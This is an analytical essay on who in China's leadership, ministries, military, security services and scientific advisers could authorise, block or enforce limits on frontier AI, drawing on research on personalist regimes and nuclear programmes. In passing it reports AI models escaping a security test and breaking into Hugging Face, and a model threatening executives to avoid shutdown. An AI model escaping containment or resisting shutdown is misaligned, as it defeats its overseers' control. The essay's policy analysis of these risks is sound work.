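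Personalist and non-personalist regimes may have the same formal institutions. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) classifies Mao and Stalin as personalist rulers, but not Jiang Zemin or Nikita Khrushchev, although all four led communist parties. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, but nobody managed to remove Stalin. Monarchies can also be personalist or not, and Way and Weeks cite Michael Herb's finding that some ruling families strongly constrain the monarch.

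Some personalist rulers try to prevent a challenge by creating several armed forces that watch one another, giving the important posts to relatives, or promoting people too obscure to be a threat. Personalist rulers also tend to choose followers who share their views. In the example with the scale, this moves every veto player to the ruler's position. If he wants 9, a ban at 2 will not last long. But he could also impose a ban overnight if he came to fear superintelligence, since nobody around him would insist on 8. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect the largest swings in policy under personalist rule.

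They also argue that personalist rulers receive worse military intelligence, because advisers who depend entirely on the leader avoid telling him what he does not want to hear. Advisers could easily withhold a scientist's warning about AI for the same reason.

### Evidence from nuclear weapons

Research on nuclear weapons offers some statistical evidence on how such differences affect the pursuit of a dangerous technology. Earlier studies mostly compared democracies with dictatorships and found that they sought the bomb about equally often. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that this comparison misses an important difference among dictatorships. A personalist ruler has more to gain from a bomb than other dictators do, because it can deter foreign intervention without strengthening generals who might overthrow him. Fewer people can also object to the expense.

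According to the 2012 draft of the article, Way and Weeks studied nearly 190 countries from 1946 to 2009 and recorded whether each was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year, dropping countries from the data once they had the bomb. For most of the period they measured personalism with eight questions, including whether the politburo or its equivalent was a rubber stamp and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces.

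On one list of nuclear programmes, personalist regimes pursued the bomb in 7% of their years in power and all other regimes in 2.1%. On a second list, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. Way and Weeks then controlled for the number of neighbouring countries (a rough measure of outside threats), military capabilities and income. They left conflict history out of their main models because personalist rule itself leads to more conflict, so controlling for conflict would distort the estimate. Among countries with economies large enough to make a programme plausible, a personalist regime's odds of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year were about five times those of other regimes on the first list and six times on the second.

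Part of this gap could reflect incompetence. Libya pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without ever building one, and each of those years adds to the personalist total. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when programmes started. In a given year, personalist regimes were between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely as others to start one. But the data contain only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list, and four of the eight estimates are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

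Autocracies without a personalist ruler did not differ significantly from democracies. This fits the idea that a party or junta can restrain a leader about as well as voters can, although with so few programmes a real difference could easily be missed. Restraint also has limits, since the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India all built nuclear weapons as democracies.

A 2015 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk described a study in which leaders who had been rebels were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had never rebelled. If former rebels are also more likely to become personal rulers, some of the effect that Way and Weeks attribute to institutions could come from the leader's background.

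The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is fairly weak for the decision to start a project today. A nuclear weapons programme is expensive, earns nothing and may bring sanctions, so a ruler's colleagues have good reasons to oppose it. Weeks told Preston Schmitt, in an interview for the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, that personalist leaders do not feel those international consequences in the same way. An AI project can make money from the beginning, private companies do much of the work, and no treaty forbids it. A party leadership or junta has much less to object to, so the gap between personalist regimes and other autocracies is probably smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons.

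Secretly breaking a prohibition would be much more like seeking nuclear weapons. The project would be costly to hide, and discovery might bring sanctions or worse, so colleagues would again have reasons to object. A ruler with no colleagues to satisfy would be more likely to go ahead. But a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, might escape the ruler's control, and a ruler who cares mainly about his own survival may take that risk seriously.

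A ruler who decides to build something may also fail. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, noted in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that some dictators who sought the bomb failed spectacularly. A personalist regime may also abandon a programme, as Libya's did in 2003.

### A test for telling a veto from influence

Four questions can help to sort the people around a ruler into those who decide, those who can block, those who advise and those who carry out orders. Nobody seems to have tested them as a set, but they follow from the research on vetoes and power-sharing:

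- Does a law or settled practice give this person authority over the decision?
- Does he or she control something that the project needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as chips, electricity or money?
- Could he or she make the leader suffer for ignoring a refusal, alone or with allies?
- Has he or she ever stopped something the leader wanted, and stayed in office afterwards?

A decider has the authority to decide and cannot be overruled. A blocker cannot start a project alone but can withhold agreement or a resource, and the leader cannot replace a blocker without serious trouble. The head of the chip office controls something essential, but she is not a blocker because she has no protection against dismissal and so carries out orders. A scientist whom the leader telephones every week is an adviser unless the scientist's refusal would harm the leader. The general in the capital could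 be a blocker if he finds out about the project and cares enough to organise against it.

The best evidence that someone has a veto is a record of blocking policies, since authority on paper may mean little. The lack of such a record is much weaker evidence that they don't have one, because a leader who expects the generals to refuse may never put a proposal to them. A single rejected proposal can also mislead, because the leader may not have wanted it very much. The most convincing cases are those in which the leader had publicly committed to a policy and then had to abandon it.

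Who has a veto may depend on whether the state is starting a project, accepting a prohibition or lifting one, and it can change quickly. After a purge, a general who could have stopped a project a few months earlier may be following orders.

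## Who in China's party leadership authorizes frontier AI?

Chinese law does not seem to require developers to get permission to train a frontier AI model. They need money, chips and electricity, and have to register with a regulator before offering the model to the public. The officials who control these things can slow a project, but they work under party bodies that ultimately answer to Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary.

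### The chain of authority

Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, mapped China's party and government bodies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), written to help American officials choose counterparts for a planned dialogue. Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven most senior leaders, are at the top. Below them, party commissions set the direction for particular policy areas, and some use a ministry or agency as their office. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government. According to Sheehan, the party holds the real power and controls state bodies through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside them.

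| Body | Who leads or oversees it | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang, Standing Committee member | Science strategy; the Ministry of Science and Technology is its office |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who took over the chair from Xi | Internet policy; the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is its office |
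| Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Xi, with Premier Li Qiang as vice-chair | Economic policy; Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office |
| State Council | Li Qiang | Issued the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI Plus" plan of 2025 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Zheng Shanjie, a protégé of He Lifeng | Coordinates AI policy, leads AI Plus and plans computing infrastructure |
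| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees it | Industrial uses, technical standards and testing |

These were the officeholders in mid-2026, and the party congress due in autumn 2027 could change several of them. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, runs a separate hierarchy.

The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have written almost all of China's AI regulations. According to Sheehan, the bodies above them matter a great deal for political direction and approval but seldom work on the details. This makes it hard to tell whether a rule issued by the CAC began as an instruction from Cai Qi or as an official's draft that Cai approved without much thought.

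The NDRC's role is especially unclear. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, who had spent the previous two years cracking down on technology companies and now wanted to encourage them again. They apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this role. Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group for this purpose, and he does not know how well the coordination works. The NDRC also has ties to He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang, but Sheehan cannot tell how much influence these ties give it. He describes parts of the map as informed speculation, because outsiders find turf wars inside the Chinese government very hard to follow.

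### From funding to release

A private Chinese company that wants to build a model more capable than any that exists first needs money. The NDRC has significant power over state funding, and the Ministry of Science and Technology helps to pay for major national projects, so either could turn the company down. A refusal would hurt a developer that relied on the state, but DeepSeek's founder paid for its early models out of his own hedge fund, so officials had no grant to withhold. There is no well-known case of a funding refusal ending a frontier project.

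Chips give officials more leverage. American export controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy, and state news agency Xinhua's analysis *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) says that China is still considerably behind in advanced chips. Chinese regulators have added their own restrictions. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier, it had reported that DeepSeek delayed a new model after the authorities encouraged it to train on Huawei chips and the training kept failing. Officials therefore seem to have delayed a frontier model already, but unintentionally. They wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and nothing suggests that they wanted less capable AI.

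Once the company can start training, the main check is an ethics review, which China requires for research in sensitive fields, including some AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology promoted these reviews for years, but the industry ministry took the lead when the government wrote them into a final regulation for AI in 2025. A committee inside the developer usually does the review. It could in principle object to a project, but its members work for the company that wants to build the model. There seems to be no public case of such a committee stopping a frontier training run.

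Once a model is ready for the public, the CAC is the main gatekeeper. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under the technical standard that accompanied the rules, developers write at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The tests concentrate on what Chinese officials call "content security", so explaining how to organise a protest is a much more obvious problem for a model than being too good at AI research.

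The tests are gradually covering more risks. Sheehan reports that over the past two years or so the CAC and its subordinate bodies have begun to address psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). The Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. In 2025 two of the CAC's subordinate bodies published a framework of AI risks that gives considerable space to extreme ones, such as humans losing control of AI, and a standards group is now turning it into technical standards. In a 2026 People's Daily commentary, *Mastering the Swift Horse of AI*, Meng Fanzhe wrote that the authorities had ordered a mandatory national safety standard for agents.

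The CAC has delayed releases. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had stalled AI features that Apple and Alibaba wanted to launch together on iPhones in China, and linked the delay to the trade war with the United States. There seems to be no public example of the CAC refusing a leading Chinese developer's model because it was too capable. This is weak evidence that it never has, because the CAC names the services it registers but not those it rejects, and a developer whose application is in trouble would presumably fix the model quietly and try again.

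The 2023 rules also leave a large gap by exempting companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This is sensible for chatbots, because one that nobody can use will not influence public opinion. But a company could also train a superintelligence and use it only inside its laboratory, without registering it. Some developers have plans close to this. Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Zhipu, the Chinese company also called z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

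The final decision is whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power needs to run it. Chinese developers have generally been free to publish weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of five specialists on a speech Xi gave in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. If she is right, the regulator would gain a power to stop frontier models, which it has not visibly done so far, but only after developers have built them.

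### Does Xi decide alone?

One view of Chinese politics is that Xi decides everything important, so the officials in the table carry out his orders and only his assent matters. The main alternative, "fragmented authoritarianism", comes from research on China in the 1980s. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied decisions about oil, coal and dams. They found that authority below the top leaders was split between ministries and provinces, many of which had the same rank and so could not give each other orders. A large project needed many of them to cooperate, and any that disliked it could hold out for better terms or delay it until someone senior stepped in.

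Ministries, provinces and engineers argued for decades about the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. When the National People's Congress approved it in 1992, about a third of the delegates voted against it or abstained, a very unusual result for that body.

Susan Shirk's *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993), which applied the idea of a selectorate to China, explained why leaders let agencies settle policy among themselves. The Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, formally elects the top leaders, but the leaders appoint the officials who sit on it. Shirk called this "reciprocal accountability". An ambitious leader needed support on the committee, which he could win by giving ministries and provinces what they wanted. Delegating also saved leaders effort. They usually approved whatever the agencies agreed on and intervened only in a deadlock, so an agency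 could block a proposal by withholding its agreement.

Much of this has changed under Xi. In 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the presidency's two-term limit, and Shirk argued in an article that year that China was returning to personalistic rule. In 2022 Xi took a third term as general secretary, with allies filling the Standing Committee and no obvious successor. Unhappy officials in a province or ministry no longer have a rival leader to turn to. Purges have also thinned the Central Committee, and only 168 of the 205 full members elected in 2022 attended its meeting in October 2025. In Shirk's terms, Xi can still hold the committee's members to account, but they have lost most of their ability to do the same to him.

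The case of Ant Group, a financial technology company, suggests how quickly the top leadership can act. In November 2020, regulators halted its stock market listing, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally. If he wanted to shut down a Chinese AI company, the NDRC and the others in the table would be very unlikely to stop him.

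But agencies also bargain over AI policy. In April 2023, the CAC alone issued draft rules on generative AI that required developers to guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate. Seven agencies, including the NDRC and the ministries responsible for science and industry, signed the final version three months later. It asked developers only to take effective measures to improve their data, and it explicitly exempted research. Agencies that wanted a strong AI industry had apparently gotten the CAC, whose main job is censorship, to loosen the rules.

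A second example is China's answer to the British and American AI safety institutes. In 2024 some Chinese experts urged the government to create one, partly so that China could join an international network of them. Sheehan was told that several parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it. After months of debate they settled on an "association" of existing organisations instead of a single institute, and launched it in Paris in February 2025. Sheehan doubts that it is equivalent to the British or American institutes, and finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

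These examples are broadly consistent with the Ant case. Xi had not publicly committed himself to strict data rules or a powerful safety institute, so the agencies were not defying him. They seem to bargain over questions he has left open, which he can settle whenever he likes. By the test in the previous section, a veto player should have stopped something the leader wanted and stayed in office. No civilian agency in China is known to have done that over AI, so although these agencies are influential and sometimes obstructive, they are probably not veto players.

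The two views therefore suit different decisions. No official has to approve the start of a frontier project, though many could obstruct it. A prohibition on superintelligence would almost certainly need Xi's personal agreement, but enforcing it would depend on the agencies that Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about. The NDRC would have to find the large data centres, the industry ministry would have to deal with the companies, and provincial governments would have to close facilities that they had worked hard to attract. Any of them could delay without openly disobeying. Xi could presumably lift the ban as easily as he had agreed to it.

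### What the leadership has said

Xi's view may matter more than anyone else's, but outsiders often see only fragments of what he says. In April 2025 he spoke at a Politburo study session on AI, after a lecture from an expert. According to the official summary, he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for the state to mobilise resources nationwide. He also described the risks of AI as unprecedented and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The summary can be read as a plan to catch up with the United States or as a sign of growing concern about safety. The first reading seems stronger, because the instructions about chips were far more specific than those about danger.

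The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) has similar priorities. Xinhua summarises its AI goals as breakthroughs in core technologies and full implementation of AI Plus, the plan to spread AI through industry and public services. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), a set of essays in the party magazine Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei quotes the plan in a passage about data, applications and productivity. Neither Xinhua's summary nor Yang's passage mentions general AI, meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks.

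One interpretation is that Beijing wants useful AI in factories and hospitals and is not trying to build superintelligence. This fits Yang's essay, in which he called AI a production tool without consciousness and listed panic about machines replacing humans among the popular confusions. The other interpretation is that the phrase "breakthroughs in core technologies" is broad enough to include general AI, and that companies will pursue it whether or not the plan emphasises it. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies now take general AI seriously but not superintelligence. If this is right, their leaders and the government may be authorizing steps towards superintelligence without expecting it to arrive.

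Xi spoke at greater length on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how humans should get along with thinking machines and called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted his explicit reference to "loss of control". He had warned of it in January, during a Politburo discussion of future technologies in general, but this was his first known mention of it as a risk of AI in particular.

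Arcesati was still unsure whether China's leaders worry about AI pursuing goals of its own. In Chinese policy documents, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Louis Puel argued in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's race for AI is inseparable from preserving the party's control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a meaningful change of posture and connected it to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. A country with leading models gains more from showing foreign customers and governments that it takes their fears seriously. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Schaefer took the speech as a sign of tighter regulation, but noted that Xi had also reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI despite the safety concerns.

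In the speech, Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and Arcesati suggested that "inherent" might reflect concern about flaws in model design. Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, explained the distinction that December in a People's Daily essay, *Accelerating a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development* (2026). He counted false outputs, misuse of data and deepfakes among the inherent and applied risks, but put systems going out of control among the secondary ones. Zhang is not senior enough to settle what Xi meant, but his essay suggests that not all officials heard the speech as a warning about how engineers build models.

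A few days after the speech, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (2026), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal, Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk. But Zhong firmly rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI, and blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. Meng, writing in *People's Daily*, presented the investigation of the break-in as an argument for open source. Hugging Face's engineers had turned to a Chinese open-source model because safeguards prevented several closed models from helping.

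The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in the party magazine *Qiushi*. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published under the name Qing Yuan, stated that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not expect, and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted by Thibodeau, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Five months earlier, Yang had told readers of another party magazine that AI was a tool.

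There are reasons not to read too much into the warning. Thibodeau pointed out that some people may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". The warning is also only one sentence in a long article that does not ask anyone to slow down. Much of the rest concerns poor countries' lack of access to AI, conflicting international rules and American export controls. Qing Yuan used the threat to human survival to argue that no country can manage such risks alone, which supports the international AI organisation that China had just founded in Shanghai.

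Still, somebody approved the sentence for *Qiushi*, and the editors evidently did not regret it, because they repeated the passage on the journal's website eleven days later in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). State media had already published a more cautious position in February, when China Daily carried Zeng Yi's interview with a People's Daily commentator under the headline "Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry". Officials can now cite the party's own journal when they raise the danger of superintelligence in a meeting, which probably makes it safer to do so.

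None of this has made Beijing willing to stop. In September 2026 it rejected American calls to slow development, as Prashant Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Zhang's essay, published two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, repeated Xi's demand for human control but did not mention human survival. It proposed safety assessments and continuous monitoring for high-risk uses of AI and, where the law requires it, official permission to enter the market. If Beijing also required permission to train frontier models, a particular official would have to approve each one.

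## Can China's military, security services or scientists block a project?

Xi Jinping also has reasons to listen to several groups outside the civilian ministries. Generals command the troops who would probably settle any struggle over the leadership, the secret police can investigate almost anyone, a few academics have lectured to the Politburo, and company heads run the laboratories. As with the civilian agencies, a group has a veto if it has authority or control over something essential and can make Xi regret ignoring its refusal. The case for a veto is stronger if the group has stopped him before.

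### The generals

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission. Article 93 of the constitution gives its chairman, Xi, overall responsibility for its work. The officers on the commission can advise him but cannot outvote him. No known rule requires a civilian company to consult them before training a model.

China's military is mainly a customer for AI. In a 2019 white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and military units have been buying tools for it. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. Military spending on AI is presumably much higher now, but civilian budgets have grown too. In February 2025, Alibaba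 alone promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. A company of that size could lose every military contract and still afford to train a frontier model.

Officers also have more reason to want AI soon than to delay it. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that they worry about poor data and about systems too unreliable to trust in combat. They mostly treat these as problems to solve. A general might well object to putting an untested model in charge of missiles, but he seems to have much less reason to stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from building a better one.

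If he did object, he would need some way to hurt Xi, and the purges of the past three years bear on whether he has one. In 2022 the commission consisted of Xi and six officers. In July 2023 the Politburo held a study session on military governance. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, a wave of purges followed, including the removal of nine generals that December. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, had already lost his post. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 45 officials purged from the military and the arms industry between 2023 and July 2025. By then Miao Hua, who ran the military's political work, had been removed from the commission, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman, had disappeared from view. The party expelled both in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and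 Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and one officer, Zhang Shengmin, who enforces military discipline.

Zhang Youxia's fall can be read as evidence that officers hold no veto. Zhang was a combat veteran whose father had fought alongside Xi's, and Xi had kept him on well past the usual retirement age. Six months before his fall, Ajirotutu and colleagues described Xi as heavily reliant on him. Yet Zhang could not protect himself, and no troops visibly moved to help him, so he could hardly have protected a policy.

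The other reading is that Xi purged the generals because he feared they did have a veto, or could acquire one. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that a leader who fears a coup should shrink the coalition. Of the 45 officials, 17 were operational commanders, who have fewer chances to take bribes than officers who buy equipment or decide promotions, so corruption alone is a less convincing explanation for their removal. The Beijing Garrison, one of the most important units for protecting the leadership against a coup, went more than four months without a commander in 2025, its longest gap since the early 1960s. When Zhang and Liu fell, the military's own newspaper made a political charge against them, accusing them of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission.

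Both readings could be right about different years. The generals may have had some collective power to punish Xi in 2022, which he saw and then removed. Ajirotutu and colleagues were unsure whether Xi was directing the struggle or responding to it. They saw no sign that his personal authority had eroded, but thought that losing Miao and the political officers under him had almost certainly weakened Xi's ability to shape the army as an institution. That is still far from the army being able to refuse his orders. No public evidence connects any of these removals with a dispute over AI.

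The closest example of blocking concerns the military's own affairs. When Xi reorganised the armed forces, he had to leave the ground troops dominant and decided against imposing outside checks on the military. Most of the generals from that time are now gone.

So the military is unlikely to have a veto over the start of a civilian frontier project, and confidence in this is fairly high. A prohibition is a harder case because commanders could keep inspectors out of military data centres or move the chips. The military could probably undermine an agreement this way, but it is much less clear that it could stop Xi from signing one.

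The answer might also change suddenly, because Xi is 73. The military restored order in the Cultural Revolution and played a vital part in the transfer of power after Mao's death, so whoever commands it when Xi dies or falls ill may have a say over many policies, including AI. Until then, opponents of a project would find it hard to coordinate. Party rules require leaders to meet in formal, recorded settings, and those who confer anywhere else invite suspicion of forming a faction. Since 1949, nobody has permanently removed a supreme leader of the party.

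### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security handles both foreign intelligence and secret policing. It was decentralised for much of its history, and party leaders chose its ministers partly to keep it weak. Under Xi it has become more prominent and apparently more influential, according to Greitens (2025), a specialist in authoritarian security agencies. But the reforms that gave the ministry more power over others also tightened the party centre's control of it, so it is probably less independent of Xi than before.

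The ministry's formal role in AI is modest. It helps test models for cyber vulnerabilities, a process overseen by the internet regulator (the CAC), and it is one of the agencies that can review a company's data practices on national security grounds. In July 2021, officers from the ministry and six other agencies moved into the offices of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it listed its shares in New York against the regulator's wishes. The following year Didi left the exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. If the agencies moved into an AI laboratory in the same way, they could stop work there for as long as they chose.

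In its public statements on AI, the ministry has mostly warned about leaks and propaganda. In a June 2026 post, which the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism published in translation, it told the public to be careful with "AI transfer stations", services that resell access to Chinese and foreign models. A year earlier it had warned that poisoned training data could mislead public opinion.

The fullest statement of its views came on 13 September 2026, when the minister, Chen Yixin, published a long article in the CAC's magazine. He listed six risks:

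- hostile forces using generated text and video to spread political rumours;
- automated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- espionage and data leaks;
- foreign technology monopolies and export controls;
- strains on law and social order;
- changes in the way wars are fought.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). In the Chinese text, carried by the financial site JRJ, he also complained about security holes in the "lobster", an open-source agent tool that became a craze in China in early 2026.

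China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also asked for more research into chips and basic software, and for faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight.

That is a programme for both control and speed, with very little restraint. In the translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen called AI a new arena for rivalry among the major powers and wanted a systemic leap in China's capabilities, with security as the baseline. His six headings all concern what people, companies or foreign governments might do with AI, or what AI might do to Chinese society, and none is about loss of control over AI. The order of the headings fits Puel's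 view that the party's first concern is its own control.

The internet regulator was closer to the concerns behind the Statement on Superintelligence. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, an official in its cybersecurity bureau, had listed five AI risks on 1 September. The second was that jumps in model capability were overturning the usual approach to safety and that extreme risks of losing control were emerging. The day after Chen's article appeared, the regulator released a new version of its AI safety framework, which also treats loss of control as a core risk but is only guidance. The two agencies work together on testing, yet they described the danger quite differently within a fortnight, and only the regulator, which is also a censor, mentioned loss of control.

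Chen's request for a law on research and development could matter more than his list of risks. The current rules exempt models kept in the laboratory. A law that covered them could require approval before training, and a ministry that had asked for stronger security reviews would be an obvious candidate to take part in those reviews. This is an inference, since Chen did not propose a training licence. The police are also becoming more involved in how companies operate. In December 2026, according to the business outlet Yicai, the Ministry of Public Security reminded companies that registering a model is an entry procedure and does not prove that the model is safe. The ministry also said that its officers inspect whether network operators and data processors meet their legal duties.

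For now the security services can probably stop any particular company, but only while Xi tolerates it. They have no known way to punish him for overruling them. Zhou Yongkang, who ran internal security as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, has been serving a life sentence since 2015. Chen worked under Xi in Zhejiang province and later led a campaign to purge the police and courts of disloyal and corrupt officials, so he knows well how risky it is to build an independent power base. The ministry is not known to have stopped any AI policy that Xi wanted. This conclusion is a little less certain than the one about the military, because the ministry works in secret and a successful objection might leave no trace.

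### The scientists who advise

People discussing who influences Beijing on AI often mention four names. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who signed the Statement, is dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and has received a personal letter of praise from Xi. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and has lectured at three Politburo study sessions. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, founded a centre for international security at Tsinghua. Zhu Songchun (also written Song-Chun Zhu) directs a state-backed institute in Beijing that is trying to build general AI.

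Yao, Xue and Fu Ying have told their government for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they have achieved a good deal. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concern began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese researchers signed an American open letter on extinction risk and others attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which made the subject respectable in China. Once Britain and the United States had founded safety institutes, the advisers could press for a Chinese counterpart.

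The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its members include universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. The oddest member is a centre for industrial development that helps run a semiconductor trade association and had little to do with AI policy. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent the development side against the safety side. The association's main job is to speak for China abroad and advise the government. It does not test frontier models, although several of its members do. Singer and colleagues call the association's creation a significant victory for those who had long warned of catastrophe, but judge that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

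The advisers got an institution by showing the government that it already had a reason to want one, but the institution has no power to block anything.

Their influence on language is easier to trace. ChinaTalk noted that Xi's call for early warning systems, made at a Politburo study session in April 2025, closely resembled documents the association had handed out in Paris two months earlier. At that session Xi also described AI as a potential "international public good". Xue had been the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". If Xi's speechwriters borrowed the phrase, they changed its meaning, because Xue meant protection from AI and Xi meant the benefits of spreading it. By September 2026 Chen Yixin had also used the phrase, while presenting China as the open alternative to Western monopolies.

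The study sessions are a poor place to change a leader's mind, because they usually broadcast a view he already holds. Party officials choose the lecturer and work on the text with him, which took over three months for one professor in 2013, and there may be three dress rehearsals. Both of the experts who have lectured the Politburo on AI, in 2018 and 2025, had spoken publicly about its risks, which is mildly encouraging for those who favour caution. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rightly points out that not all policy in China comes from Xi, and that scientists' ideas shape how officials frame a problem in the first place. Even a lecturer who has to please Xi may have helped to form Xi's opinions earlier.

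Outside China the advisers act more freely. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another signatory of the Statement, met Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the dialogues the four began in 2023. In a joint statement, they warned that unskilled groups could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Fu Ying's centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed to open an official dialogue. The unofficial talks may have made that easier, but the two presidents made the decision.

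#### Speed, caution and waste

Other advisers want AI as fast as possible. Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes them as accelerationists who expect AI to advance every industry and partly make up for an ageing population. He also describes a growing number of sceptics, who have little in common beyond their doubts. Yao speaks of existential risks and cites a model that threatened executives to avoid being shut down. Economists worry about jobs. Mei Hong, a former head of the national computing society, thinks people exaggerate isolated successes, and Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears that provinces will copy one another's projects and pile up bad debts.

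Zhu Songchun fits neither camp well. He has dismissed the current field as exciting on the surface and chaotic underneath, and complains that large language models have crowded out the basic research he favours. But he still wants to build general AI, by a different route, so campaigners for a slowdown would be wrong to count him among the sceptics. In 2023 he proposed that China pursue general AI with the same determination it once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

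The complaint that most visibly reached Xi was about waste. In July 2025 he asked a party conference whether every province really needed to go into AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Acting on that kind of scepticism might speed up frontier work, since cancelling surplus provincial projects would free chips and money for the strongest companies.

No adviser has authority over a project or controls anything it could not get elsewhere. Yao has trained many of China's best computer scientists, but they do not need his permission to work. If Xue resigned in protest, the government would suffer some embarrassment abroad. As far as anyone knows, no adviser has ever stopped an AI project that Xi wanted. The conclusion that the advisers cannot block a project deserves the most confidence of all, though they may still have mattered a lot.

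### Persuading Deng Xiaoping

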